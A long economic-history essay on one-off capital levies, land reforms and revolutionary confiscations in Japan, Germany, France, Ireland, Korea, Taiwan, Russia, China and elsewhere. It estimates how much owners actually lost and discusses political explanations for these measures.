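Japan's parliament approved a one-off property tax in November 1946, during the American occupation. *The Capital Levy Law* (1946) taxed what each household owned, minus its debts, on 3 March 1946. It exempted furniture, clothes and graves, and households worth 100,000 yen or less paid nothing. Above that, the rate rose in fourteen steps, from 25% on the first 10,000 yen to 90% on anything over 15 million. Each rate applied only to the slice of wealth in its band, which gives these results:

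| Household's net wealth (yen) | Tax (yen) | Share taken |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 41,000 | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 541,000 | 54% |
| 5,000,000 | 3,616,000 | 72% |
| 20,000,000 | 16,616,000 | 83% |

Owners had little chance to avoid the tax. The government had frozen bank deposits in February, and the date for valuing wealth had already passed when the law was enacted. Officials added most gifts made since 15 November 1945 back to the giver's wealth. According to O'Donovan, the government could also buy any asset at the price its owner had declared, which discouraged people from understating values.

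Hirota, in *Capital Levy and the Dissolution of Landlordism*, dates the start of the levy to February 1947. Consumer prices more than doubled between 1946 and 1947, but the tax was a fixed sum based on the earlier values. If a household had 1 million yen in shares and their price had doubled by the time it paid, the tax took 27% of their value instead of 54%. A household with 1 million yen in the bank kept 459,000 yen, which bought less than half of what it had bought a year earlier. Many landlords could not gain from rising prices because land reform was taking their tenanted fields at the same time.

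O'Donovan reports that the tax still raised over 10% of national income in the year of collection, mostly from the richest 2 or 3% of the population. But it came after the rich had lost most of their investment income. In *The Evolution of Income Concentration in Japan, 1886-2002*, Moriguchi and Saez (2006) find that the top income share collapsed between 1938 and 1945. They attribute the collapse mainly to wartime regulation and inflation, and argue that the occupation reforms made it hard to reverse.

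### West Germany's equalisation levy of 1952

West Germany taxed people whose property had survived the war and used the money to help refugees and people who had lost their homes or businesses. The tax was a flat 50% of their net assets on 21 June 1948, the date of the currency reform. O'Donovan explains that the 50% rate symbolised an equal sharing of losses. Because owners could pay in quarterly instalments until 1979, few had to sell anything.

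Each year's instalments, including interest, came to about 4 to 6% of the levy. Farmers paid the lowest rate and businesses the highest. The owner of a business worth 100,000 marks in 1948 owed 50,000 marks and paid 3,000 a year. If the business earned 5% a year, the payment took 60% of its profit at first. If its value and profits then grew by 8% a year in money terms, the payment took only 13% of the profit after 20 years. For a rentier whose income did not grow, the payment kept taking the same share, though families whose wealth fell far enough could get discounts or deferrals.

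Brassac (2026), in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment*, puts the total liability at about 60% of West German national income in 1952. Payments averaged 2.2% of national income in the 1950s, 0.9% in the 1960s and 0.3% in the 1970s. They add up to about 30% of a year's national income, half the original share, because the economy grew so fast. O'Donovan describes a faster decline, from 2.3% of GDP at the start to about 1.3% by the mid-1950s, but agrees that growth and steady inflation made the debt much easier to pay.

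Inflation shrank a similar levy in France far more. The French tax of 1945 took up to 20% of wealth and up to 100% of wartime gains. Deductions cut the tax on wealth to an average of 3.7%, and prices then rose by about 50% a year while people paid in instalments. Brassac calculates that a liability of 12% of national income in 1945 produced payments of 2.1% in 1946, 1.2% in 1947 and 0.3% in 1948. In 1948 France also briefly taxed men under fifty who could not prove they had worked in 1947.

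Economists disagree about how often capital levies succeed. Barry Eichengreen's *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* (1989) concludes that they usually fail, because long public debates give owners time to move their money abroad. He treats Japan as an exception that depended on an occupying power, and the IMF's *Once And For All* (2013) repeats this view. O'Donovan objects that Eichengreen left out nearly all the other levies after 1945, including the German one, which a democratic parliament debated for years. Governments then strictly limited moving money abroad, whereas levies in Germany and Austria after the First World War had set off large capital flight. Germany's levy after 1945 therefore shows that a democracy can impose a heavy levy, but it probably doesn't show that a democracy can do so when owners are free to move their money abroad.

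### Why governments taxed the rich so heavily

One explanation is that once poorer people can vote, they elect governments that tax the rich. If so, tax rates should rise soon after a country widens the vote, rise more where wealth is more unequal, and stay high as long as everyone can vote. A related theory is that the threat of revolt raises taxes. In that case, taxes should rise wherever owners fear revolution, even if few people can vote.

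Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that mass war leads states to tax the rich more heavily, because a state that conscripts millions of mostly poor men has to convince them that the rich are making a sacrifice too. Their theory predicts that taxes rise sharply in countries that raise mass armies, change little after smaller wars, and fall as memories of mass war fade.

*Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012) tested whether widening the vote or mobilising for war raised inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000. It compared the change in tax rates in countries that did either with the change in other countries over the same years. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that the study covered 19 countries, that mass war mattered more than universal suffrage, and that only wars of mass mobilisation raised taxes on large fortunes.

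France fits the war theory well. All French men could vote from 1848, yet Parisian rentiers paid very little tax until the First World War. The British record is more mixed. About half of the rise from 8% to 80% came between 1914 and 1919 and between 1930 and 1940. Liberal and Labour governments made the other increases in peacetime, though the Labour government of 1945 owed its victory partly to the war. Neutral Sweden raised taxes on large fortunes steeply in 1947, which the theory does not easily explain.

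The causes are hard to separate because they often occurred together. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to all adult men and to most women over 30, partly in recognition of their war service, and the Russian Revolution had just frightened owners across Europe. The German levy also fits more than one theory. It spread the losses of a mass war, but Hughes (1991) shows that Germans also saw levies of 50% or more as the only way to compensate war victims who might otherwise turn radical.

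### The retreat since the 1970s

British taxes on wealth fell even though everyone could still vote, which suggests that the franchise alone had not kept them high. The top rate on investment income dropped from 98% in 1978 to 40% in 1988. Estate duty had peaked at 85%, according to the IEA, but the present inheritance tax has a single main rate of 40%. Britain began to tax lifetime gifts in the 1970s, then in 1986 exempted most of them again if the giver lived for another seven years.

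Saez and Zucman (2022) report in *Wealth Taxation* that eleven European countries had a yearly wealth tax in 1985. Boadway and Pestieau's *An Annual Wealth Tax* (2021) lists later repeals, including Germany's in 1997, Sweden's in 2007 and France's in 2018, which left France with a tax only on real estate. Scheve and Stasavage write in *Is the Estate Tax Doomed?* that Austria, Canada and Sweden abolished their estate taxes while inequality in rich countries was rising.

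Japan began cutting taxes on the wealthy much earlier. According to a speech published by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, Japan cut its top income tax rate from 86% to 55% in 1950 and abolished a new tax on net worth in 1953, soon after the occupation ended.

Owners' influence explains part of this. In 2024 the British government announced a limit of £1 million per owner on a tax exemption for farms and family businesses, but raised it to £2.5 million after months of protest by farmers. Owners had also become freer to move money abroad as governments lifted exchange controls. Some taxes were also badly designed. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 1995 that the wealth tax unfairly valued land far below shares, and the government let the tax lapse instead of revaluing the land.

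Yearly taxes are especially easy to reverse, because opponents can try to repeal them at every election. As O'Donovan points out, a one-off levy fixes the debt at the start, so later lobbying can achieve less. Cutting rates later also doesn't return what a family has already paid. A family that lost 80% of its fortune in 1950 needed the remainder to grow fivefold to recover.

Campaigners are trying to bring back heavier taxes, so far with little success. In February 2025 the French National Assembly approved a yearly minimum tax of 2% on fortunes above €100 million, but the Senate rejected it in June, and the Assembly voted down a similar proposal in October. In November 2025, 78% of Swiss voters rejected a 50% tax on inheritances above 50 million francs, although only a few thousand people were rich enough to be affected. A Californian health workers' union has proposed a one-off 5% tax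 on billionaires for the state's November 2026 ballot. It would apply to billionaires who lived in California on 1 January 2026, but the union published the plan the previous autumn, which gave them some weeks to leave.

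## Land reform and the landlords it bought out or expropriated

Land reform takes particular fields and gives or sells them to the people who farm them. Its main targets have been landlords who lived on rent. A wealth tax, by contrast, takes part of a fortune's value and usually lets the owner decide what to sell.

Most land reforms set a ceiling on how much land anyone may keep and fix a price for the rest, usually a multiple of the yearly harvest, the rent or the land tax. The state pays the landlord in cash, bonds or shares, often over many years. It then transfers the land to the tenants, who typically pay in instalments. Suppose a landlord has ten hectares, the ceiling is three, and the price is two years' harvest. If his tenants paid half the harvest in rent, he gets four years' rent for each of the seven hectares he loses.

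### What compensation was worth

The real compensation rate is the present value of what the landlord received, after inflation, divided by the market value of the land:

*R* = (1/*V*) × Σ *Pₜ* / [(1 + *π*)(1 + *r*)]^*t*

Here *V* is the market value, *Pₜ* is the payment in year *t*, *π* is the inflation rate, and *r* is the real return the landlord could have earned elsewhere. A state might take land worth 100 and promise 80 in ten interest-free yearly instalments. If inflation is 10% and *r* is 5%, the landlord receives 39% of the land's value.

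Market value is the hardest part to estimate. Rent controls and rumours of reform push land prices down before the state buys, so a payment that matches the price at the time of purchase can still be far less than the land was worth a few years earlier.

### Ireland

Irish landlords got the best terms of any considered here. Courts had been setting farm rents since 1881, and a series of acts lent tenants money to buy their farms. But landlords willing to sell on those terms eventually ran out, as a speaker recalled in Hansard (1909), and purchases would have stopped without further inducement.

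Under the Irish Land Act of 1903, the British government lent tenants the whole price, paid the landlord in cash, and added a 12% bonus from public funds. Tenants repaid the loan over about 68 and a half years. One of the earliest large sales was of the Duke of Leinster's estate, about 45,000 acres mostly in County Kildare. *The sale of the Leinster estate* (2013) describes how his trustees sold it in November 1903, while he was still a minor.

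Suppose a tenant who had paid £100 a year in rent agreed to pay the state £80 instead. Under the acts of the 1890s, he paid 4% of the price each year, so the landlord got £2,000, or 20 years' rent. The 1903 act cut the yearly payment to 3.25%, so £80 a year covered a price of about £2,460. Walter Long, the minister responsible for Ireland, made the same comparison in Hansard (1905). The bonus raised the landlord's total to about £2,760. Invested at 3.5%, that would earn him £97 a year, probably at least as much as he had kept from £100 of rent after paying an agent and writing off arrears.

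In the same debate, an Irish MP complained that the average price had risen from 17 to 24 years' rent. With the bonus, landlords were getting nearly 60% more than before. But the market had been very poor when the earlier prices were set, because banks were unwilling to lend on Irish land. The courts had also cut many rents by about a fifth, and then by about another fifth at a later revision. A rent of £100 in 1903 might therefore have been £156 in 1880, and £2,760 was less than 18 years' rent at the older rate.

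By 1914 tenants had bought 9.2 million acres for just over £82 million, according to the Irish Farmers Journal's *The Irish land question*. A second, less generous act in 1909 paid for most sales in government stock and introduced limited powers of compulsory purchase. *Land Purchase Acts of 1903 and 1909*, an encyclopedia article, puts the eventual total under the two acts at just under 11 million acres and over 320,000 holdings.

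### Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

Japan's reform of 1946–50 paid landlords very little, although the original price was not especially low. According to Ouchi's *The Japanese Land Reform*, the government calculated land prices in autumn 1945 from the price of rice and the cost of growing it, then never changed them. The official rice price rose about 41-fold by 1950, so the price of an average paddy field fell from the value of about two harvests to about 5% of one year's harvest.

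If two harvests was a fair price for land in 1945, money that reached a landlord in 1950 was worth about 2% of his land. Landlords who got cash earlier did better, but many received bonds that paid a fixed number of yen. Most landlords probably ended up with less than a tenth of their land's value. Many also owed the property tax of 1946–47.

The Japanese state bought 1.74 million hectares, according to the Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries, in *Japan's post-war agricultural land reform and subsequent agricultural land system*. Ouchi writes that millions of landlords who had depended entirely on rent lost their livelihood, but that number seems too high. Even two million landlords would have lost less than a hectare each on average, and few people could have lived on the rent from that.

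Taiwan's government tried to avoid this problem when it broke up private estates in 1953. It paid landlords 2.5 times the yearly harvest, 70% of it in bonds and 30% in shares of state companies. The bonds paid 4% interest over ten years, and the state redeemed them in rice or sweet potatoes, so inflation could not erode their value. Taiwan Review, a government magazine, contrasted this with Japan, where compensation had looked "almost like confiscation".

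Landlords still lost a good deal. At a real discount rate of 10%, the bonds were worth about 54% of the official price. Kim and Wang's *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961* (2024) describes both the bonds and the shares as undervalued. If the shares sold for half their stated value, the bonds and shares together were worth 69% of the official price. The government had also capped rents in 1949 at 37.5% of the harvest, down from around 50%, and Taiwan Today, another official publication, acknowledged that this had lowered the price of tenanted land. If land prices fell in line with rents and the official price matched the new level, landlords got about half of what their land had been worth before the cap.

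South Korea also set the value of its bonds in rice, but it paid them in cash at an official rice price well below the market price. The 1950 law set compensation at one and a half harvests, paid in five yearly instalments. *Land Reform in Korea* (2012), a study for a series on Korean development, puts the real value of land at three harvests, twice what the law promised landlords. The Korean War began within three months of the law, and by 1953 wholesale prices in Seoul had risen about 26-fold.

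Shin's *Land Reform in Korea, 1950* reports that the government had paid landlords only 28% of the money due by 1954, when the last instalment should have arrived. At market prices, the compensation was worth about a quarter of the promised rice. Since landlords were promised one and a half harvests for land worth three, they received about 13% of the land's value. *Land Reform in Korea* elsewhere gives a higher range of a sixth to a quarter.

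The tenants gained less than the landlords lost. They paid the government in grain for the land it had bought, and the government passed on only about 53% of the proceeds to the landlords. Shin calculates that a farmer with one chungbo, about a hectare, owed 63% of his harvest each year in land payments, taxes and other charges, more than he had paid in rent.

Many Korean landlords had sold land before the reform. Tenanted land fell from 1.47 million chungbo in 1945 to 0.83 million in June 1949. Part of the decline came from American authorities distributing about a quarter of a million chungbo of formerly Japanese land, but private sales account for much of the rest. According to Shin, the sellers got more than the price the law later set.

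### Mexico, Egypt and India

Mexico's constitution of 1917 allowed the government to take land from large estates and give it to villages. President Lázaro Cárdenas distributed about 18 million hectares between 1934 and 1940. Owners were supposed to get bonds based on the value they had declared for tax, which was often far too low. Most Mexican owners never received even these bonds. American owners had a powerful government to press their claims, and in 1941 Mexico agreed to pay the United States $40 million for its citizens' losses of land and other property.

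Egypt's army officers passed a land reform in September 1952, seven weeks after they overthrew the king. They limited each owner to 200 feddans, about 84 hectares, and paid for the land above that limit in 30-year bonds at 3% interest. In 1958 the government halved the interest and extended the term to 40 years, and in 1964 it cancelled the compensation. An owner who had held his bonds throughout would have received interest equal to about 24% of the promised principal, and none of the principal itself.

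India's states abolished the zamindars, landlords who also collected land revenue, mostly in the early 1950s. In Bihar, compensation ranged from 20 years' net income for the smallest zamindars to three years' for the largest. The law allowed payment in 40 equal yearly instalments with 2.5% interest. On those terms, the smallest received about 80% of their old income each year and the largest about 12%, in rupees that steadily lost value. If the land was worth 20 years' net income, then at a 6% discount rate the payments were worth about 60% of the land's value for the smallest zamindars and 9% for the largest.

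The table gives rough estimates for all seven countries. The compensation rates depend heavily on the assumed market value.

| Reform | Land transferred | Recipients | Promise to landlords | Real compensation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1903 and 1909 acts | 4.4 million hectares | 320,000 holdings | About 24 years' rent plus a bonus (1903 terms) | Over 100% of earlier sale prices |
| Taiwan, 1953 | 139,000 hectares | 195,000 families | 2.5 harvests in crop bonds and shares | 50–70% |
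| India, 1950s | Rights over about 40% of farmland | 20 million cultivators | 3 to 20 years' net income (Bihar) | 9–60% (Bihar) |
| South Korea, 1950 | 330,000 hectares bought from landlords | 919,000 households | 1.5 harvests | 13–25% |
| Egypt, from 1952 | 340,000 hectares | 340,000 families | 70 times the land tax, in bonds | Under 25% |
| Japan, 1946–50 | 1.74 million hectares | Several million households | About 2 harvests, in fixed yen | Under 10% |
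| Mexico, 1934–40 | 18 million hectares | 800,000 people | Bonds based on taxable value | Near zero for most Mexican owners |

### How the laws treated absentees

Japan's law treated absentee landlords more harshly than resident ones. A landlord who lived in the same village, town or city as his land could keep about one hectare of tenanted land, while one who lived elsewhere had to sell all of it. Living there allowed a landlord with two tenanted hectares to keep about half, but it made little difference to one with fifty, who could keep only about 2%.

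South Korea's land reform let a family keep up to about three hectares if it farmed the land itself. An owner who rented that land out to tenants lost all of it except a small garden plot, even if he lived next to it. In Taiwan, by contrast, landlords could keep three hectares of medium-grade paddy and continue to rent them out, according to Taiwan Today.

Taiwan's law was much harder on joint owners, who often held small shares of inherited land. It generally took their tenanted land without the three-hectare allowance. According to figures cited by Kim and Wang, around 87,000 joint owners lost nearly 100,000 chia (about 97,000 hectares). This was roughly two-thirds of all the land transferred in 1953 but only about 1.1 hectares per owner, so much of the land came from people with modest inherited rents.

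Ireland's acts let absentees sell on the same terms as resident landlords. Indian zamindars could usually keep land they cultivated "personally", which often included land that hired labourers worked for them.

Living nearby also helped owners evade the law. In the year after the war, Japan had about 27,000 disputes over landlords trying to take land back from tenants. In South Korea, Shin reports, influential local men usually sat on the committees that supervised the reform, and even owners who had given up farming could postpone a sale by convincing a committee that they would return to it. The government bought only 63% of the land it had expected to buy. Absentee owners with no friends in the village presumably found such evasion harder.

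### What became of the landlords

The South Korean government wanted landlords to become industrialists, so it accepted their bonds at full value as payment for factories that Japanese owners had left behind. Few landlords made the change. *Land Reform in Korea* cites a survey of 418 large landlords in the southwestern Honam region, and 47 of them (11%) became industrialists. A government scheme to help landlords change occupation had about 3,400 potential candidates, but only 181 applied and 20 succeeded. Five landlords in Jeonju used their bonds to take over a textile factory, then found that they also needed cash to run it and lost the business within a year.

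Most landlords had too little to invest. Shin found that 82% were owed less than 50 suk of rice, or about seven tonnes. Because payments were late and the country was at war, they sold their bonds to brokers for 30 to 60% of their value and lived on the proceeds.

The buyers did much better. Someone who bought a bond for 30% of its face value and used it to pay for a factory more than tripled his money. The founders of the companies that became the Doosan, SK and Hanwha groups used land bonds this way. Over half of the general compensation went into buying formerly Japanese property, so land became industrial capital, though mostly for new owners.

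Some landlords also used education to keep their position. South Korea's law paid schools and universities twice the normal price for land, and some landlords gave their estates to a school foundation that they then ran. The number of private universities rose from 10 in 1943 to 49 in 1953. Other landlords had already paid for their children's degrees, and the children maintained the family's standing through business. In Japan, according to Ouchi, many former landlords and their children similarly entered the professions or took jobs in village offices and farm co-operatives, though some became destitute.

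Taiwan compensated landlords with shares in four state companies, but local elites soon acquired many of the shares. Kim and Wang cite research that found that prewar elites dominated the companies' boards after 1954 and that few of the compensated landlords sat on them.

Irish landlords became pure rentiers, holding securities and mortgages instead of dealing with tenants and agents. Mc Carthy (2017), in *From landlord to rentier*, follows them to 1933, through wartime inflation, a long fall in bond prices and the crash of 1929. Generous compensation also meant that a careless heir could lose more. Lord Edward FitzGerald, a younger brother of the Duke of Leinster, sold his future rights in the family estate to a financier to pay his debts. When he unexpectedly became duke in 1922, the income went to the financier and he received £1,000 a year.

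### When governments take land

Albertus (2015), a political scientist, argues that land redistribution is likely when rulers are politically separate from the landlords and face few courts, legislatures or other institutions that can block them. Rulers who do not depend on landlords gain by destroying a group that might later challenge them. Pressure from the countryside makes reform more likely still.

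Albertus finds, using worldwide data since 1900, that land redistribution has been more common under dictatorship than under democracy. This contradicts the old idea that poor majorities vote to take property from the rich. His dissertation, *Political regimes and redistribution*, reached a similar result for Latin America, where many new democracies failed to redistribute even though most voters would have gained.

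Taiwan and Egypt fit this theory well. Taiwan's rulers owned almost no land on the island. They had fled mainland China, where Communists had won peasants' support by promising them land. In 1947 their troops had killed thousands of people while suppressing an uprising led by the local urban elite. Egypt's officers had taken power from a king who was the country's largest landowner, and no parliament could stop them.

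Other accounts stress the Cold War. Chiang, Fan and Hsu (2025), in *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine*, describe the reforms in Japan and Taiwan as a strategy to contain communism, and *Land Reform in Korea* gives the Communist threat as the most important reason for success across the region. The Philippines also had an armed Communist revolt, and in 1952 an American adviser, Robert Hardie, proposed a sweeping reform. But landlords were part of the governing coalition, and President Quirino called the report a national insult. Washington soon lost interest too, so the case can't fully separate the two explanations. It does suggest that revolt and foreign advice achieve little while landlords control the government.

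In Japan, foreign occupation created the separation between rulers and landlords that Albertus's theory requires, because the occupying army could overrule the landlords. The Japanese government, afraid of food riots and communism, passed its own reform in December 1945, but it let landlords keep so much land that neither tenants nor the Allies were satisfied. General MacArthur ordered broad reform on 9 December 1945, and a much stronger law followed in October 1946 (Williamson 1951, *Land Reform in Japan*).

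Ireland, South Korea and India fit the link with dictatorship less well, since elected legislatures passed all three reforms. But in each country, landlords had lost much of their political support. Korean landlords had collaborated with Japanese rule, and many Indian zamindars had sided with the British. India also illustrates Albertus's point about institutions. A court struck down Bihar's law in 1951 because it compensated large and small owners at different rates, and parliament had to amend the constitution to save it.

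These seven countries aren't a proper test of the theory, because all of them carried out a reform. Albertus's data is more useful, though dictatorships have been common in poor farming countries with very unequal landholding, where there was more to redistribute. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022) adds that some autocrats redistribute mainly to prevent a move to democracy. In such cases, demand for the vote helps cause the reform even though no election brings it about.

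Political influence seems to explain the terms better than the type of regime does. Irish landlords still had allies in the Conservative government and seats in the House of Lords, and they got cash and a bonus. Korean landlords had a party in the National Assembly that delayed the law but could not get them a good price. K-Developedia, a Korean development archive, notes that left-wing groups had wanted to take the land without paying for it, so even the low price was a compromise.

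### Reversals and restitution

Landlords have occasionally recovered their property after a change of regime. Guatemala's elected government gave land to about 100,000 families from 1952. The government that followed the 1954 coup returned nearly all of it. Chile's military government gave back roughly a third of the land that its predecessors had expropriated before 1973. Both reversals came quickly, before the new holders had secure titles.

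Later changes usually helped people who still had land. In 1992 Egypt passed a law that ended controlled rents and secure tenancies five years later, so owners could again charge market rents. Mexico stopped distributing land the same year and let villagers gain full title to their plots, but the old estate owners got nothing back.

After 1989, several eastern European countries returned farmland to former owners or their heirs, often with limits that excluded large estates. Romania's first law returned at most ten hectares per family, and Czechoslovakia's law covered only property taken after February 1948. Reunified Germany refused to return the estates that Soviet authorities had seized between 1945 and 1949, and later paid the heirs a small part of the estates' value.

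Japanese landlords lost their court challenge when the Supreme Court upheld the reform in the 1950s, but they kept lobbying. In 1965 parliament granted them about 150 billion yen in total. This came to roughly 85,000 yen, less than the price of a tonne of rice, for each hectare the state had bought.

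## Confiscation in the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions

Most landlords who lost fields to a land reform kept their houses, savings and shares. Revolutionary governments in France, Russia and China took several kinds of property within a few years, so dividing a fortune between land, bonds and a business protected owners much less.

### French church land and feudal dues

The French monarchy was close to bankruptcy in 1789. On 2 November the Constituent Assembly, the elected body that was writing a constitution, put all church property at the disposal of the nation. The Church owned between 6 and 10% of French land, some of it for over a thousand years, and rented much of it to tenants. Over the next five years, local governments auctioned about 700,000 church properties that covered 6.5% of the country (Finley, Franck and Johnson, 2020, *The Effects of Land Redistribution*).

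The state promised the clergy salaries and pensions in return. A parish priest was supposed to get at least 1,200 livres a year, more than many had earned before, but the government stopped paying in 1794.

The government gained little from the sales. It issued paper notes called assignats, which holders could exchange for confiscated property, and then printed far more of them than the property was worth. Buyers could pay in instalments, so they profited as inflation reduced the real value of what they owed. In the summer of 1795 an assignat was worth about 3% of its face value in coin. A buyer who still owed 6,000 livres could clear the debt for about 180 livres in silver.

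France abolished feudal dues in stages. These were payments peasants owed to a lord, often on land they otherwise treated as their own. In August 1789 the Assembly voted to end the feudal system, but in 1790 it ruled that peasants had to buy out most dues attached to land, usually at 20 times the yearly payment. In July 1793 a more radical parliament cancelled the remaining dues without compensation, so a lord who had expected 2,000 livres for dues of 100 a year got nothing. He could still charge ordinary rent on land he owned outright.

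Finley and colleagues studied how the sales of church land affected farming in 194 of France's 534 districts. Where the government had sold an extra 10% of the land, wheat yields in 1841 were about 9% higher, after adjusting for soil, access to markets and region. Farmers there also left less land fallow, and more manufacturers of drainage pipes worked nearby. Finley and colleagues argue that the auctions removed overlapping old rights that had made land hard to sell or improve, and led to larger farms. The advantage faded later in the century as other districts sorted out property rights.

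The size of this effect is uncertain, because the Church may have owned land with advantages that the data do not show. Finley and colleagues also used the distance to the nearest bishop's seat to predict how much land the Church had owned. This method gives an effect about six times as large, which is hard to believe for the sale of a tenth of a district's land. Neither method gives any sign that losing church landlords harmed farming in the long run.

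### French émigrés and bondholders

Nobles lost land mainly if they left the country. *The Oxford Handbook of the French Revolution* reports nearly 130,000 people on the official lists of émigrés. The historian Donald Greer found that only about a sixth of émigrés were nobles, and most nobles stayed in France. The government seized the émigrés' property in 1792 and began large-scale sales in 1793. It eventually sold about 400,000 properties, covering 3.5% of the country.

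Émigrés' families could legally keep some of this property out of the auctions. Some wives divorced absent husbands to reclaim their dowries, and relatives or agents bought back estates for the owners. Other émigrés recovered unsold land from the state, first under Napoleon and then after the monarchy returned in 1814.

*La noblesse et les biens nationaux dans le departement de l'Eure* examines the Eure, a part of Normandy where nobles had owned nearly a quarter of the land. They bought church property, lost other land through emigration, and came out of the Revolution weakened but not ruined. If nobles owned a quarter of the land across France, they lost at most about 14% of their land in the émigré sales.

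People who had lent to the state did worse. In September 1797 the government kept a third of its debt on the books and repaid the other two-thirds in paper that holders could use to buy confiscated property. The paper soon lost nearly all its value. Creditors who had been owed 3,000 livres a year in interest were now owed 1,000, whether or not they worked, and until 1800 the government did not reliably pay even that in coin.

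In 1825 only about 100,000 rich men could vote, and many members of parliament were former émigrés or their relatives. Parliament voted compensation with a face value of nearly a billion francs for owners whose land the state had sold, while the buyers kept the land. For much of this land, the law set the compensation at 18 times its 1790 income and paid it in 3% bonds. A family whose estate had earned 5,000 francs a year got bonds that paid 2,700 a year, after about 32 years with nothing. Discounted to 1793 at 5% a year, these payments were worth about 11% of the land's value, slightly less than South Korean landlords received after 1950.

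Noble families nevertheless recovered much of their position. In *Capital and Ideology* (2019), Piketty reports that nobles made up roughly half of the richest 0.1% of Parisians at death just before the Revolution, and 25 to 30% in the first decade of the nineteenth century. Their share was back to 40 to 45% by 1830–1850. It then fell to about 10% by 1900–1910, without further land confiscation, as new fortunes from industry and finance overtook theirs. Piketty identifies nobles by their surnames, so these figures include some families that became noble under Napoleon.

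### Russia's landlords, bankers and industrialists

The Bolsheviks took power in November 1917 and issued a land decree the next day. It abolished landlords' ownership without compensation and covered crown and Church land, but exempted the land of ordinary peasants. In practice, village communes took most of the land, according to Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*. The communes often took the fields of working farmers too. Many of these farmers had left the commune to set up separate farms under reforms that Prime Minister Pyotr Stolypin began in 1906.

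By January 1918 the government had taken over the banks. In February it repudiated the state's foreign and domestic debts, though it promised new certificates to Russians who held no more than 10,000 roubles in bonds. In April it abolished most inheritance, and in June it nationalised large-scale industry. A family with an estate, a bank account, government bonds and factory shares could lose all four in under eight months. By November 1920 nationalisation extended to workshops with one or two workers.

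Russians who hid cash still lost nearly all its value, because by July 1921 prices were about 80,000 times their 1913 level. The Bolsheviks had expected the banks to hold large private assets that the state could use immediately, but Harrison and Markevich conclude that the seized wealth contributed little to the budget.

Some landlords stayed on their former estates and farmed a peasant-sized plot until the government ordered them to leave in 1925. Russia passed no general law to return confiscated property, even after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Some families did keep other advantages. Tomila Lankina, a political scientist, argues in *The Estate Origins of Democracy in Russia* (2022) that descendants of the educated groups of tsarist society often became Soviet doctors, teachers and engineers. These people lived on salaries, so their success is evidence about the value of schooling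 rather than about how long passive income lasts.

### The French holders of Russian bonds

Foreigners lost as much as Russians. More than a million French people owned Russian securities, and during the war Russia had borrowed another $4.5 billion, nearly all from the British and French. The French government supported the bondholders' claims, but it could not make Russia pay, because Russia did not need to borrow in Paris.

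The Soviet government became more willing to negotiate when it wanted foreign loans again. It settled with Britain in 1986, and British bondholders were paid largely from Russian money frozen in London since the revolution. A token repayment in 1987 helped the Soviet Union return to the international bond market, almost 70 years after the default.

France settled a decade later. Under agreements of 1996 and 1997, Russia paid $400 million in instalments. About 316,000 French holders registered claims, so the average was less than $1,300 each. Before 1914 the French had invested roughly 12 billion francs in Russian bonds and companies. The gold in that many francs was worth about $37 billion in 1997, so the settlement repaid around 1% of the original sum, without interest.

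### War communism and the collapse in output

The economic system of these years, which included nationalised industry and forced grain deliveries, later became known as war communism. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, estimate that income per head halved between 1917 and 1919. The table shows their estimates of output on the territory that became the Soviet Union, as a percentage of the 1913 level.

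| | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 | 1920 | 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale industry | 73 | 31 | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Small-scale industry | 78 | 74 | 49 | 44 | 49 |
| Agriculture | 80 | 61 | 53 | 50 | 45 |
| Total national income | 82 | 50 | 43 | 42 | 38 |

Russia's output fell most steeply in 1918, before the heaviest fighting of the civil war. Large-scale industry, which the government nationalised first, lost more than half its output that year, while small-scale industry, which was still mostly private, lost only about 5%. Markevich and Harrison take this timing as strong evidence that confiscation and rule by decree did more damage than the fighting.

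But large factories also lost military orders when Russia left the First World War in March 1918, and the German occupation of Ukraine cut off much of their coal. The records for that year are the worst of the period. The comparison between large and small industry therefore probably overstates the effect of nationalisation.

Farming allows a better test, because there was no fighting in some provinces. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants reduced the area they sowed by a fifth in provinces with fighting and by 12% in those without. Rye yields in the central grain region in 1918 and 1919 show a similar pattern, with falls of over 30% and over 20%. If sowing would have fallen by 12% everywhere without combat, other causes explain about three-fifths of the fall in the provinces with fighting. Confiscation was only one of those causes, because the peaceful provinces also sent men to the army and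 lost trade with the rest of the country.

The loss of landlords can't explain much of this damage either. From the summer of 1918 the government took grain from peasants and gave them little or nothing in return, so they had no reason to grow more than they ate. Harrison and Markevich think this was the main reason the economy failed to revive once the fighting stopped. In France, the people who bought church land could sell what they grew, and yields were higher on average where more land had changed hands.

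Russian output recovered after the government let peasants sell their surplus again from 1921. By 1928 income per head was about 3% below its 1913 level, although the old owners had got nothing back.

### Chinese landlords

Under a law of October 1947, China's Communists took landlords' land in the areas they controlled during the civil war. They extended the policy to most of the country after they won in 1949, and by early 1953 they had given about 47 million hectares to some 300 million people. Landlords received no payment, but they could keep an ordinary share of land if they farmed it themselves, and under the land law of 1950 they could also keep shops and factories. Crowds at village meetings beat many landlords, and officials executed others. Estimates of the deaths range from several hundred thousand to two million or more.

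According to official figures, landlords made up about 4% of rural households before the reform and owned 38% of the farmland, so they held roughly ten times as much land per household as the average. Afterwards they owned about 2% of it.

### Five per cent for Chinese capitalists

Business owners got gentler treatment at first. In 1952 the government fined many of them heavily for tax evasion and other offences, and in 1956 it turned almost all remaining private firms into state-controlled joint companies. Officials valued each owner's stake, and the state promised to pay 5% of that value a year until 1962. It later extended the payments, but stopped them in 1966, at the start of the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign against supposed enemies of socialism.

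An owner whose stake was valued at 100,000 yuan received 5,000 yuan a year for about ten years and never got the 100,000 back. At a discount rate of 5%, the payments were worth about 39% of the stake's valuation. The true recovery rate was probably lower, because many businesses were valued well below what they had been worth. If a business was valued at half its real worth, the owner recovered about 19% of that worth.

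Few people could live on this income. About 1.14 million people shared interest on 2.4 billion yuan, averaging around 105 yuan a year each, or about two months' wages for a state employee. Many recipients were small shopkeepers who kept working. A few large industrialists received enough to live very comfortably as rentiers for ten years under a communist government. Their income depended entirely on that government, which they could not influence, and the payments ended without any change in the law that they could contest.

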